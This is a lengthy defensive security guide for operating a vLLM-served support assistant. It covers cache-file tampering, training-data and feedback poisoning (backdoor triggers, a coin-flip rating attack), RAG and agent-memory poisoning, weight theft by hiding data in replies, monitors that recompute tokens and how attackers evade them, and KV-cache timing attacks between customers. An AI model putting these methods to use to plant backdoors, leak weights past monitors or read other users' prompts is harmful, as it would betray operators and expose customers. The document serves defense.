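To run faster, vLLM compiles parts of the model into code for the server's processors and saves the result for the next start. By default, it stores these files in `~/.cache/vllm`, along with tuning data and downloaded files such as tokenizers. vLLM loads them without checking their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code. Anyone who can write to the cache directory may therefore be able to take over the server.

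An intruder who exploits a flaw in vLLM could write a malicious file to the cache and regain control after engineers install a fixed version, because the program loads the file when it restarts. The digests of the weights would all still match, so checking them would not reveal the file.

The simplest remedy is to replace a compromised server with a new virtual machine that builds its own cache. Compiling takes time, so a company that starts servers often may prefer to build the cache once. In that case, it should compile on a clean machine, add the files to the signed manifest, and make the cache directory read-only on the inference servers. It has to rebuild the cache when it changes the vLLM version or the processor type.

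File permissions should limit the cache to the user that runs vLLM. If engineers turn off compile caching, Triton, one of the compilers that vLLM uses, saves its files in `~/.triton/cache`, so they should protect that directory too. The vLLM project warns operators not to share cache directories with untrusted users or mount them from untrusted storage.

### How few examples can poison a model

The release path keeps unapproved files off the servers, but customers can still influence the weights through the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker might need little data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally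 more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the trigger is present. In this case, the model would write nonsense after the trigger. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a clear effect.

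The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A second set of experiments was closer to the support assistant's retraining. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

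These results conflict with one recommendation in the May 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, which suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. The experiments indicate that clean data does little when it is mixed with the poisoned examples. Training on clean data afterward did weaken one backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

It isn't clear how far the figure of 250 applies elsewhere. The largest model tested had less than a fifth of the assistant's 70 billion parameters, and writing nonsense is a simple behavior to teach. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later safety training that most public models receive.

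Anthropic also argues that getting any text into a particular training set is harder than writing more of it, so the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem. That is a fair point for most models, but the support assistant makes access much easier because any customer can write messages that the company may later use for training.

### Learning from customers' conversations

A customer has less control than Souly and colleagues had in their experiments, because the customer writes only the questions, not the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this for services that learn from users' ratings. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then clicks "thumbs up" whenever the false statement appears. Retraining on these ratings makes the model more likely to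 give the false statement, even when later users ask about the subject without mentioning a coin.

The coin flip gets the model to say something it would otherwise almost never say. It also keeps the model from giving the false answer every time, which would leave training little to reinforce.

Hillel and colleagues first measured how much false knowledge a model could learn from ratings under ideal conditions. They inserted poisoned examples directly, making them 10% of a set of 2,000. The retrained 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open questions. Its score on a general test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Using only prompts and ratings, the attack also taught models invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

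A tenth of the training set is a large share for one customer of a busy service to supply. An attacker could more realistically reach that share at a small company that retrains on a few thousand rated conversations, because most customers never rate anything and a determined attacker can rate hundreds of replies.

CISA and its partners say operators should protect user feedback to the same standard as training data and revalidate the model each time they add feedback. The support assistant's export job and the engineers who approve its batches can make several checks.

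- **Limit each customer's share.** With a cap of five conversations per account in each batch, 250 poisoned examples would take 50 accounts. The cap works better if only accounts with a real purchase count.
- **Remove near-duplicates.** Attackers often reuse a template. The agencies recommend this step mainly for data quality, but it also makes repetition less effective.
- **Drop conversations in which the customer dictates the answer.** Coin flips, role-play and requests to repeat a sentence have little value for customer support.
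- **Choose the answers to learn from.** The safest examples are replies that an employee wrote or approved. A "thumbs up" from a customer should only suggest which conversations an employee reads.

The agencies also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance point to drift, the gradual change in what customers ask about, while abrupt changes point to an attack. This distinction may help detect crude poisoning, but a backdoor doesn't affect normal performance until someone uses the trigger. The agencies describe filtering malicious data as a best-effort task.

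Data from the web needs a different check. Many public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and change the files that people download later. According to CISA and its partners, this can cost as little as $60. If the publisher of the list includes a digest for each file, the company can discard any download that doesn't match.

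### Fine-tuning interfaces

Some companies let customers upload examples and get back a customized version of the model. The assistant's company doesn't, but a company that sells model access might. The customer writes both the questions and the answers in those examples, so they have all the control that Souly and colleagues had. According to Zhou and colleagues, attackers have also used such interfaces to remove a model's safety training.

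When customers fine-tune a model, the provider should accept only text examples, never model files, and should run each customer's job under an identity that can read only that customer's data. The job usually produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the main model's behavior. The adapter should go through the same scan, evaluation and signing as a full release. If the provider loads each adapter only for the customer who made it, a poisoned adapter can't affect anyone else. Customers' examples should enter the shared model's training set only after a separate review.

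### Document stores and memory

A document store can change the assistant's answers without any training. If the company adds a document search, the application code finds passages related to each question and puts them in the prompt. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. The attacker needs far fewer documents than for poisoning training data because the search selects those that match the question.

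The company should decide who can add documents, and give that permission to an identity that neither the gateway nor the inference servers can use. Each document needs a recorded source, an approver and a digest. Files that a customer uploads should be searchable only in that customer's conversations. Deleting a bad document from every copy of the index takes effect at once, unlike removing a bad training example.

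Assistants that write their own notes between sessions create another path. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, after a malicious document had led them to save a harmful rule in memory. Each agent was given up to five harmless tasks, then a prompt that should activate the rule. The attack's success rate didn't fall consistently with more tasks, and it remained high in several settings after five, so an operator can't count on ordinary use to remove a bad note from memory. Each note should belong to one customer, have an expiry date, and record the conversation or document it came from.

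### Updating weights on live servers

Some newer systems retrain the model while it serves users. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on vLLM. The system stores recent conversations with a score for each, trains an adapter on random samples of them, and loads the new adapter into the running server. In the paper's test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to follow complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. With the best training method, its success rate rose from 27% to 75%.

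The method could help a support assistant that faces new tricks every week. But the published procedure goes straight from training to serving, with no step for evaluating or signing the adapter. A poisoned conversation could influence other customers before any engineer saw it. Each conversation can also stay in the pool for reuse for 25 to 50 weight updates, depending on the training method. A live model can fail without an attacker, too. With one method, performance collapsed when the researchers kept conversations for 50 updates instead of 25.

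In this experiment, an automatic checker scored each reply against the rules, so hostile conversations taught the model to resist. If users supplied the scores instead, an attacker could reward the model for giving in, as Hillel and colleagues did.

vLLM can also load adapters into a running server through `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, which is off by default and takes two settings to enable. The project warns that loading adapters this way isn't secure and that only trusted administrators should be able to reach the path. The path does require the API key, unlike `/update_weights`.

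The support assistant doesn't need updates every minute. If the company wanted it to learn faster, it could produce an adapter each night and automate the release. The evaluation job would run a fixed set of tests, the release program would sign adapters that passed, and the servers would load them by digest. The first version could go to 1% of customers for a few hours, with the previous adapter ready to restore. Because automated tests would replace the two engineers' approval, the company should release adapters this way only while the assistant's answers can do limited harm. If the assistant could issue refunds by itself, a person should still approve every change.

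## Protecting stored weights and limiting how fast they can leave

A signature stops servers from loading a tampered model but doesn't prevent copying. The company also has to limit who can read the weights and make copying 140 GB slow enough for someone to notice.

### Counting the copies

If the support assistant runs on ten inference servers and the company keeps three older versions of its model, the company has 28 full sets of weights. Ten are in the servers' memory and ten are on their local disks. Release storage holds six: the current model, a second copy of it, the three older versions and the last candidate. The training zone has the other two, one inside a checkpoint and one on the evaluation machine.

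The company can delete 13 of these copies. Each server can erase its disk copy once vLLM has loaded the weights, though it has to download them again after a restart. The training zone can erase both of its copies after a release, and the storage service can delete old candidates automatically. The older versions have to stay for rollbacks, and they need the same protection as the current one.

Deleting copies works better for weights than for most secrets. A company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research institute RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Knowledge of how to train a model is much harder to contain because it also exists in documents, conversations and people's heads.

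### Two people and a separate key

Engineers have no permission to read the assistant's weights and rarely need it, since they can usually debug the assistant from its logs and answers. But anyone who controls the storage policies could grant that permission, so the company should require two people to approve any change that makes the weights easier to reach, such as adding a reader, loosening a policy or restoring a backup. One person should be able to tighten a rule alone, because there may not be time to find a second approver in an emergency.

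This works only if nobody can bypass the approval. The deployment tools, rather than engineers' own logins, should have permission to change policies. A stronger method splits a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

The storage service encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a master key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a separate device that uses keys without revealing them. To read the weights, a program needs both access to the file and permission to have the module decrypt the data key. If an engineer exposes the storage bucket by mistake, strangers still can't read the weights.

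An intruder who controls an inference server can read the weights even if they are encrypted in storage, because the server holds them unencrypted. Some hardware can make such an intrusion harder by withholding the decryption key until the server proves which software it is running.

Bandwidth limits can't stop someone from stealing the keys, because a typical data key is only 32 bytes long. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup needs only the key to open it. The company should encrypt backups and older versions under a different master key that the inference servers have no permission to use. It should also monitor how often programs ask the module to unlock a key. If ten servers each start once a week, an eleventh request in a week should trigger an alert.

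### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarize them as follows.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organizations |
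| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

RAND now calls these levels WSL1 to WSL5, because it has added a second scale for research know-how. An organization may reasonably choose different levels on the two scales. Level 3 is a sensible target for the support assistant's weights, because an assistant that handles refunds is more likely to attract criminals or a disgruntled employee than a foreign intelligence service.

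### The SL5 standard

Level 5 assumes a far stronger attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is version 0.1 of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed. Like NIST's planned AI overlays, the standard adapts controls from SP 800-53.

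The draft puts every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights into a weight enclave, an isolated network within a larger network that has no outside connections. Training, inference and fine-tuning happen in enclaves. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write or try out code interactively. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network link to other enclaves. If a transfer is too big for the enclave's outbound limit, staff must carry it out on encrypted disks.

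The paper is mainly for AI laboratories that are close to automating their own research, whose best models may be worth more for internal use than for sale. The paper's network has no public components, so the support assistant could not run on it, but the company can still adopt individual requirements.

| Requirement | Practicable for the company now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve operations on weights | Yes | Needs only approval software and careful permissions |
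| Only signed, listed programs run beside the weights | Yes for inference, harder for training | Engineers need another place to experiment |
| Keys stay in protected hardware | Partly | Cloud providers rent security modules, but the draft also wants a key store inside each AI processor |
| Hardware limits outbound bandwidth | Partly | A tenant can only set limits in software |
| AI processors block access by their own host machine | No | Current products fall short |
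| Shielded buildings that meet US intelligence standards | No | The company rents its machines |
| Screening of all outside data for attacks on models | Partly | Quarantine is easy, but reliable detection is an unsolved research problem |

The draft gives the example of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, whose memory isolation depends on a protected mode of the host's main processor. Commercial designs also don't try to resist physical attacks.

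SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at leading AI companies doesn't reach level 5. The draft focuses on buildings, hardware and other items that take years to arrange, so that laboratories could reach the level by 2028 or 2029. Open questions include whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

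### Capping outbound traffic

Weights are much larger than the text a model sends out, so a bandwidth cap can slow the theft of weights while leaving room for normal responses. The cap limits how much data an inference server can send even to destinations that its network rules permit.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave, around the systems that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 security controls it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model, along with two-person authorization for access to weights and a list of programs allowed to run on employees' computers. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to set limits low enough that stealing weights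 undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had broken deep into its systems. To set the limits, it also had to learn what data was leaving and why, which helped it detect other problems.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. They don't specify a number for it, since it depends on the model's size and the attacker.

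The company can base the cap on how much data its customers need. Suppose the assistant sends a million replies a day, each with 500 tokens, or about 2 KB of text. That is 2 GB a day, so a cap of 4 GB leaves room for busy days. The 140 GB of weights would take 35 days to leave under that cap, compared with about 11 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a speed that large servers commonly support.

Several details can spoil this calculation.

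- **Formatting.** Servers often send each token as soon as they produce it, in its own small package. If a package adds 200 bytes, the same million replies take another 100 GB a day. The inference server should group tokens and leave out fields that the gateway doesn't use.
- **The remote cache.** A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB in the KV cache, more than half the daily allowance. The cache therefore has to stay on the servers' side of the cap.
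- **Separate limits.** Ten servers with their own caps of 4 GB could together send 40 GB a day. One cap has to cover all of them, and all the ways out, including logs and requests to the administration zone.
- **Releases.** New weights have to travel at full speed between training, release storage and the inference servers, so the cap belongs around all three together. The release program also reads every file to compute its digest. It needs its own machine inside this boundary, away from the deployment tools that can reach the internet.

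Because the company rents its machines, it can't install a hardware limiter. It can instead route the traffic through a small relay machine that enforces the cap, and require two people to approve any increase. Someone who takes over the cloud account could still remove the relay. An attacker could also deliberately use up the allowance to take the assistant offline, so the company should set an alarm at perhaps 3 GB to alert an on-call engineer before the cap cuts customers off.

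### How long a theft would take

An intruder on an inference server may not be able to use the whole allowance. If the gateway accepts only ordinary text, one reply for each request, the stolen data has to leave hidden inside replies to accounts that the intruder controls. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the number of days this takes:

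T = M × c / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is its compressed size divided by its original size. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data, and N is the number of accounts the attacker controls.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 accounts on the support assistant, and each account receives 1.6 million bits a day in 100 replies. Brown and colleagues put s at 0.1 for text, so the attacker can extract 160 million bits of the weights a day across all the accounts. The model has 1.12 trillion bits, so stealing it without compression would take 7,000 days, or about 19 years. Account quotas and checks on reply format therefore slow this attacker far more than the cap does.

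Sending pictures as well as text would let the weights leave much faster. For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, the paper assumes 200,000 accounts and compression to one thirty-second of the original size. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, its formula gives 188 days for the weights to leave. If each user also receives one picture a day, the time falls to less than four days, because a picture contains about 50 times as many bits as the text. The support assistant accepts photographs but sends only text, and the company should recalculate before letting it send pictures.

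Compression helps a thief more than it helps an ordinary operator, because the operator needs the compressed model to run quickly, while the thief can spend time and money repairing it after the theft. If the file shrinks by a factor of 16, transferring it out under the company's cap takes about 2 days instead of 35.

The 16-fold figure comes from Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, which is closer to 14-fold. After further training, it scored 54.9% on a general multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 10-fold compression, though it received much less training after compression. The researchers also compressed a 70-billion-parameter model, the same size as the assistant's. Its weights stayed close to the originals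 even at 160-fold compression, but they did not test how well it worked. A 16-fold reduction is a reasonable assumption for planning, though nobody has shown that it would leave the assistant's model usable.

The chance that a theft lasting T days finishes undetected is (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on any one day. The table shows the case where the thief can use all 4 GB of the daily allowance.

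| File to steal | Days needed | Undetected if p is 1% | Undetected if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 140 GB | 35 | 70% | 3% |
| Compressed 4-fold, 35 GB | 8.75 | 92% | 40% |
| Compressed 16-fold, 8.75 GB | 2.2 | 98% | 79% |

A cap on how fast data can leave is therefore of little use to a company that rarely checks its traffic. To have a 50% chance of catching a thief who is stealing the smallest file, the company would need a 27% chance of detecting the theft each day.

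The formula treats p as fixed, although a thief who sends more each day is easier to notice. It also ignores the work of compressing the model on the server, which might raise an alarm. The company can estimate p by having an employee start copying a file of random data out of the inference zone on a secret date, then counting the days until someone notices. If detection takes 20 days on average over several such tests, p is about 5%.

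Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, but this failed against an attacker who knew how to undo the rearrangement.

Hidden marks worked better. The researchers wrote a 128-bit message, long enough to hold the time and the server's location, into one layer of a model and could still read it after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. Such a mark could show which server leaked the weights, though it can't prevent the theft. Marking each server's copy differently changes its digest, so the loader has to add the mark after checking the digests against the signed manifest.

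### Recomputing replies

A trusted second server can check whether an inference server is hiding data in its replies. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the server then picks one using pseudorandom numbers, which are determined by a starting number called the seed. Given the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the second server should pick the same tokens. An intruder has to change some of those tokens to hide data, so the second server looks for differences between its tokens and those in the reply.

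Rinberg and colleagues built a detection method on this idea. The service logs each request, reply and seed. An isolated verification server recomputes a random sample, and security staff investigate replies that contain improbable tokens. Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it, because the verification server already has the full reply and can process it in one pass instead of token by token.

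But uncompromised servers don't always produce the same output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the other requests in the batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could come out in more than one way. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide data only within this variation.

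The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being detected, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold.

That factor assumes an attacker who could otherwise choose every token freely, which would give about 16 bits per token. Verification cuts this to 0.5%, or 0.08 bits. The attacker with 1,000 accounts already has to write readable text and gets about 3.2 bits per token, so their slowdown is closer to 40-fold. Stealing the 16-fold compressed file would still take them 48 years instead of 14 months.

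### False alarms and trust

The paper reports two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives less than 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The rest of the text doesn't show which is right. The rate applies to single tokens, so if the company checked 10,000 replies a day, averaging 500 tokens each, honest servers would trigger about 50,000 flags at the higher rate and 500 at the lower. Staff can't investigate every flag at either rate, so the company needs a rule for combining them, which Rinberg and colleagues leave to the operator.

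The security argument also depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs honest code and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- The log contains exactly what left the service.
- The intruder can't predict which replies the server will check.
- Data can leave only in the content of replies, not through their timing or any other channel.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether outside attackers can choose the random seed. They can in its main description of the threat, but according to an appendix, they must not be able to choose or influence it. Otherwise, the appendix warns, they could send information through their choice of seed while every reply looks normal. It is safer to design for the stricter assumption.

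The support assistant can meet most of these conditions. Its application code already sets all the model options, so it can also generate the seed. The gateway should record the replies, because a compromised inference server could log one reply and send another. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the company one more copy to protect. However, it sends out only its verdicts, so it can work under a very low cap on outbound data.

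### Continuous detection

A patient attacker may change each reply so little that no single one looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) therefore combines evidence from many replies. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the earlier verification paper.

Between 41% and 87% of honest replies contain at least one changed token, so simply counting such replies would not work. The new method therefore takes into account how close the top two tokens were, because rounding often changes the winner of a near tie but almost never overturns a clear lead. The researchers first measured how often honest replies contain changes at each size of lead. Their monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when such changes are more frequent than expected, and falls when they are not, and it raises an alarm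 when the score reaches 200.

With this threshold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs. If staff repeated an ordinary test every day, it would eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated streams of 250 replies. It caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. They also tested a simple version of the earlier method. The original paper doesn't specify an alarm rule, so the researchers chose to raise an alarm at the first token the method classed as dangerous. This version missed all of these attackers and raised alarms on nearly every honest stream.

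Attackers who know the seed are harder to catch because they can limit their changes to places where honest servers also disagree. The table shows how many attackers the monitor caught as they hid more data in each token.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate | Bits per token at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% | 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.046 |
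| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.030 |

The monitor caught none of these attackers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the earlier paper's main result. This is compatible with that paper's estimate that an undetected attacker can send up to about 0.08 bits per token, because the highest rate in this test was well below that.

The company should plan for attackers who know the seed, because the vLLM server also uses the seed to pick tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a stricter design in which a separate trusted system supplies the random numbers one token at a time. The 1% guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of customers' questions stay the same, so the company would also have to measure honest replies again after each new model or vLLM upgrade.

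A low leak rate protects the weights because they are so large, but it doesn't protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 32-byte key fits into about 17 replies of 500 tokens, so the keys to the backups should never enter the inference zone.

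## Separating customers and operators on a shared server

Subnets and storage policies separate machines from each other, but they can't separate the support assistant's customers, whose conversations share one inference server's memory. They also can't stop the cloud provider from reading the memory of a machine it runs.

### Timing the first token

When the beginning of a prompt is already in the KV cache, vLLM skips its prefill, so the first token of the reply comes sooner. Every customer benefits when the shared system prompt matches. If two customers also start their messages with the same words, the match extends further and the second customer's reply begins even sooner.

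An attacker can use this difference to test guesses. Suppose the company's website starts every refund request with a line such as "Order 481516: kettle, arrived broken." The attacker opens an ordinary account, sends that line with many different order numbers, and times the first token of each reply. An unusually fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same line.

The timing signal is strong even for short matches. Research cited by vLLM found an AUC of 0.99 for prefixes of only 8 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of cached from uncached prompts. The flaw's entry in OSV (2025) still rates it as low severity. Timing only confirms text that the attacker has already guessed, but order numbers and dates are easy to guess.

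Distance from the server gives little protection. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, timed 50 cached and 50 uncached requests to each of four models on llama.cpp, another open-source inference server.

| Model | First token, cached | First token, uncached |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 318 ms | 2,998 ms |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 20 ms | 786 ms |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47 ms | 1,150 ms |
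| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 35 ms | 980 ms |

The AUC was 1.000 for every model, both on the machine itself and over an internet link with an average round trip of 78 ms. In simulations, it stayed at 1.000 until the standard deviation of the random delays exceeded 100 ms.

Longer cache matches save more work and are easier to detect. In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a cached prompt took 22% of the normal time when 2,119 tokens matched and 37% when 1,447 did. A busy server hides the timing difference because most of the delay then comes from waiting for other requests, according to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), but an attacker can try again when the server is quieter.

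With enough requests, an attacker can recover unknown text by extending a known beginning one guess at a time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists figures from earlier researchers that range from about 113 to 306 requests per token. At 200 requests per token, a 50-token message would take 10,000 requests. Quotas make that slow, but an attacker who already knows most of the message needs far fewer requests.

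### Audits of commercial services

In September and October 2024, Gu tested 17 companies that sell access to language models and detected prompt caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared the cache between customers in different organizations.

Providers have since improved. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called the providers directly. The leak reappeared when requests went through OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider treats them all as coming from one customer. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

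Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found the same problem in five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and customers who shared a credential could detect each other's cached prompts. Of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, 12 allowed cross-account cache reads, one showed none on the route tested, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. The replies reported how many input tokens had come from the cache, so the researchers didn't need to measure response times.

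On one commercial route, they also recovered eight consecutive words sent by a second test account, choosing each word from four candidates. The experiment took 258 requests, including controls. They calculated that the same procedure would take 98,370 requests with 2,048 candidates per word.

The support assistant's design has the same weakness as these relays. The gateway identifies each customer, but requests reach vLLM under the gateway's identity, so all customers share one cache. The application code has to pass vLLM something that identifies the customer behind each request. It should also remove any count of cached tokens from replies.

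### Salting the cache

vLLM accepts a value called `cache_salt` with each request and mixes it into the hash that identifies the prompt's first cache block. Each later block's hash depends on the one before it, so two requests can share blocks only if they carry the same salt.

The salt must be secret, because an attacker who learned another customer's salt and could send it could again use timing to probe that customer's cache. vLLM therefore advises against using account names as salts and recommends long random values, for example 256 bits. A salt per customer prevents all cache sharing between customers, while a salt per organization lets colleagues share a cache.

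The company can compute each customer's salt instead of storing it. Sun and colleagues recommend that relays compute an HMAC, a keyed hash that nobody can predict without the key, from the customer's identity, the model and a version number. The assistant's application code can do the same, using the account number from the login token as the identity. It should ignore any salt that a customer sends.

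vLLM applies no salt unless the request includes one, so a forgotten code path, such as a retry after an error, could put its requests back in the common cache. The small proxy on each inference server can prevent this by refusing any request without a salt.

Salting takes more memory and time because customers no longer share even the cached system prompt. If the system prompt is 2,000 tokens long, separate copies for thirty customers take 19.7 GB of cache instead of 0.66 GB. The server must also process the system prompt again at the start of each customer's first conversation. Later messages in a conversation can still reuse that customer's own cache.

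### Full separation or selective sharing

Chu and colleagues measured how much full separation delays the first token. The wait grew by 8.3% to 38.9% on Llama-2-70B, a model the same size as the assistant's, and by 2.3% to 8.9% on the 13-billion-parameter version.

An alternative, SafeKV, shares cache blocks between customers only when the underlying text looks harmless. It marks each new block as private, and background programs then check whether other customers may use it. Pattern rules look for obvious identifiers such as phone numbers, a small language model checks for less obvious ones, and the main model examines uncertain cases together with the earlier conversation. A monitor can make a block private again if its use looks suspicious.

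SafeKV cut the delay added by full separation by up to 40.58% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. The 40.58% is probably in percentage points. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) quotes a case in which SafeKV reduced the added delay from 50.41% to 11.74%, a fall of about 39 points, or 77% in relative terms.

On average, attackers could tell sensitive cached text from uncached text in fewer than 6% of attempts, but even that is a high rate when the text includes customers' addresses. The small model was about 97% accurate on short prompts but only about 50% on prompts where longer context mattered. The paper also gives two incompatible rules for the monitor. In one passage, the monitor reacts when many accounts start using a block that previously had one user, and in another, it reacts when a few accounts use a block very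 often.

A simpler compromise is to share only the system prompt. Sun and colleagues modeled this on 5,713 requests that began with long public instructions. Compared with sharing everything, it raised the cost of processing tokens by 1.7–2.5%, whereas full separation made the cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as high.

vLLM's salt can't do this, since it takes effect from the first block. But the application code can get the same result by writing the customer's account number directly after the system prompt. Customers can't change that line, so no two customers' prompts match beyond it. When Sun and colleagues inserted random markers into prompts, some local models' scores fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85, so the company should test how an account number affects answers.

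| Approach | What customers share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | Any matching text | Attackers can confirm guesses |
| Salt per customer | Nothing in the prefix cache | Slower first replies and more memory |
| SafeKV | Text that classifiers judge harmless | Classifiers make mistakes |
| Account number after the system prompt | The system prompt | An engineer who later moves the line reopens the leak |

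The support assistant should start with a salt per customer, because it doesn't depend on classifiers or on the layout of the prompt. If measurements show that repeated system prompts take too much memory, the company can switch to the account-number method.

### Media identifiers and saved conversations

vLLM normally identifies a photograph by a hash of its contents. To save time with large files, a caller can supply an identifier in a field called `uuid`, and vLLM then uses that instead of the hash. If two callers send different photographs with the same identifier, vLLM uses the one that arrived first for both.

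If the application code used file names as identifiers, two customers' uploads named `IMG_0001.jpg` would collide, and the assistant might describe the first customer's living room to the second. An attacker could also reuse a likely name on purpose and ask what the picture shows.

Salting gives only partial protection. vLLM mixes the salt into the hashes of prefix blocks, but identifiers also control two other caches, one for processed media and one for the image encoder's output. The salt isn't guaranteed to separate those. The assistant should leave out `uuid`, even though vLLM must then spend time hashing each photograph. A service that needs the field should generate a new random value for each file.

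Some servers can also save a conversation and restore it later. Ibrahim and colleagues found that llama.cpp, with this feature on, checked that a caller had a valid key but not that the conversation belonged to them. One client restored another's saved conversation in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other client's secret. Any feature that stores conversations needs an ownership check as well as a login.

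### Testing with two accounts

Sun and colleagues use a sequence of four requests that engineers can copy with two test accounts, A and B, and two long random texts.

1. A sends the first text.
2. B sends the same text.
3. A sends it again.
4. B sends the second text.

After each request, the engineers check the inference server's records for the number of cached tokens beyond the system prompt. Only the third request should have any. If the second does too, B can detect A's prompts. If the third has none, the cache wasn't working and the test is inconclusive.

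Engineers should repeat the test with the remote cache on, through every retry and fallback route, and after each upgrade. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, an outer gateway passed on each customer's identity, but an inner gateway replaced the identities with a shared value, which reopened the leak.

### What the host can read

Salting controls which requests may reuse a block, but anyone who can read the server's memory can still read the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues ran twelve customers' requests through one llama.cpp process and afterwards recovered text from eleven of the customers. Clearing the KV cache and some other data after use reduced the number of recoverable copies from 110 to 78, but they could still recover text from eleven customers.

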